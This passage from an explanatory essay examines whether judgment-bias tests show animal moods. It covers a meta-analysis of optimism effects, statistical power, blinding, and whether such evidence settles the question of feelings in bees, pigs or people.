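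Davidson and colleagues recommend giving the same people several tasks and modelling the results together. One of these could be the probabilistic reward task, in which people identify which of two stimuli appeared. Correct answers earn rewards of equal size, but one stimulus is rewarded more often. Healthy people come to favor that stimulus, and depressed people do so less. Drift-diffusion models link this weaker preference to both a lower drift rate and a less biased start point, whereas anxiety and depression predicted no difference in start point in the judgment-bias test. The two tasks may therefore involve partly different processes, but the studies tested different people in each task, so they can't settle the question. If one general expectation produces both preferences, people who show a weak preference in one task should tend to show a weak preference in the other.

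A bias might carry over between rewards but not from rewards to threats. Davidson and colleagues predict that tasks with large and small rewards will be more relevant to depression, and tasks with punishments more relevant to anxiety. This would fit the view that expectations of reward and of punishment are separate parts of mood. But then one optimistic choice would be weak evidence about the balance of reward over threat, which the argument depends on.

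### How much one result can show

Lagisz and colleagues combined 459 comparisons from 71 studies of 22 species, leaving out experiments with drugs. Animals in better conditions were on average 0.20 standard deviations more optimistic than those in worse conditions (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.37). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen animal from the better conditions will be more optimistic than one from the worse conditions about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if conditions had no effect.

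An experiment comparing separate groups would need about 390 animals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. With ten animals per group, the chance of a significant result is about 7%, compared with 5% if the treatment does nothing. A single significant result from such a small experiment is therefore very weak evidence. Testing the same animals under both conditions can reduce the number needed.

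The average includes responses to the training cues, which mood should affect least. The effect was 0.25 at the middle cue and 0.30 at the cue nearer the bad one. Some of the researchers' other analyses gave larger effects, but two of these used only the cue with the largest difference in each comparison, which tends to select differences that chance has exaggerated.

About 76% of the variation in the results reflected something other than sampling error. Lagisz and colleagues found that the animals' sex, the type of task, the cues and the rewards together explained only about 7% of the variation, so researchers can't yet predict which tests will work well.

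Comparing two kinds of test bears on Turner's idea that low mood prompts animals to save their resources. If low mood only made animals less active, it should reduce lever presses when the alternative is to do nothing, but it shouldn't affect which of two equally demanding levers an animal prefers. The average effect was 0.43 in tests with two active responses and 0.15 in tests where one response was to hold back. The difference was not quite significant, but the effect in the active tests suggests that inactivity can't be the whole explanation.

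The average is weaker evidence about valence than it appears, because Lagisz and colleagues classified conditions as better or worse by first following the original researchers' predictions, where they had stated any. The results show that treatments researchers expect to improve mood tend to make animals more optimistic, but don't independently show that the treatments improved mood. Only 113 of the 459 comparisons came from tests reported to be run by people who didn't know which treatment each animal had received. However, statistical checks found no sign that journals had favored positive results.

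### From bees to feelings

Researchers have applied the same inference to bees, and Nematipour and colleagues note that these findings have fueled debate about whether such species have emotions or consciousness. The evidence must establish more for bees than for pigs, because it has to show both that bees have moodlike states and which kind a treatment produced. A bias that carried over between unrelated tasks would therefore be especially useful evidence.

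If the inference succeeds, it establishes functional valence, meaning a state that rewards or punishers cause and that affects later choices in a characteristic way. Paul and Mendl say that such states could have these effects without being conscious. Sizer, in *What Feelings Can't Do*, goes further and argues that moods can't be feelings, in people as well as animals, if they play the causal roles that theories give them. Even if her argument fails, these models don't settle whether a bee, a pig or a person feels anything, because they describe priors, prediction errors and thresholds, and their equations would be the same whether or not the individual felt its mood.
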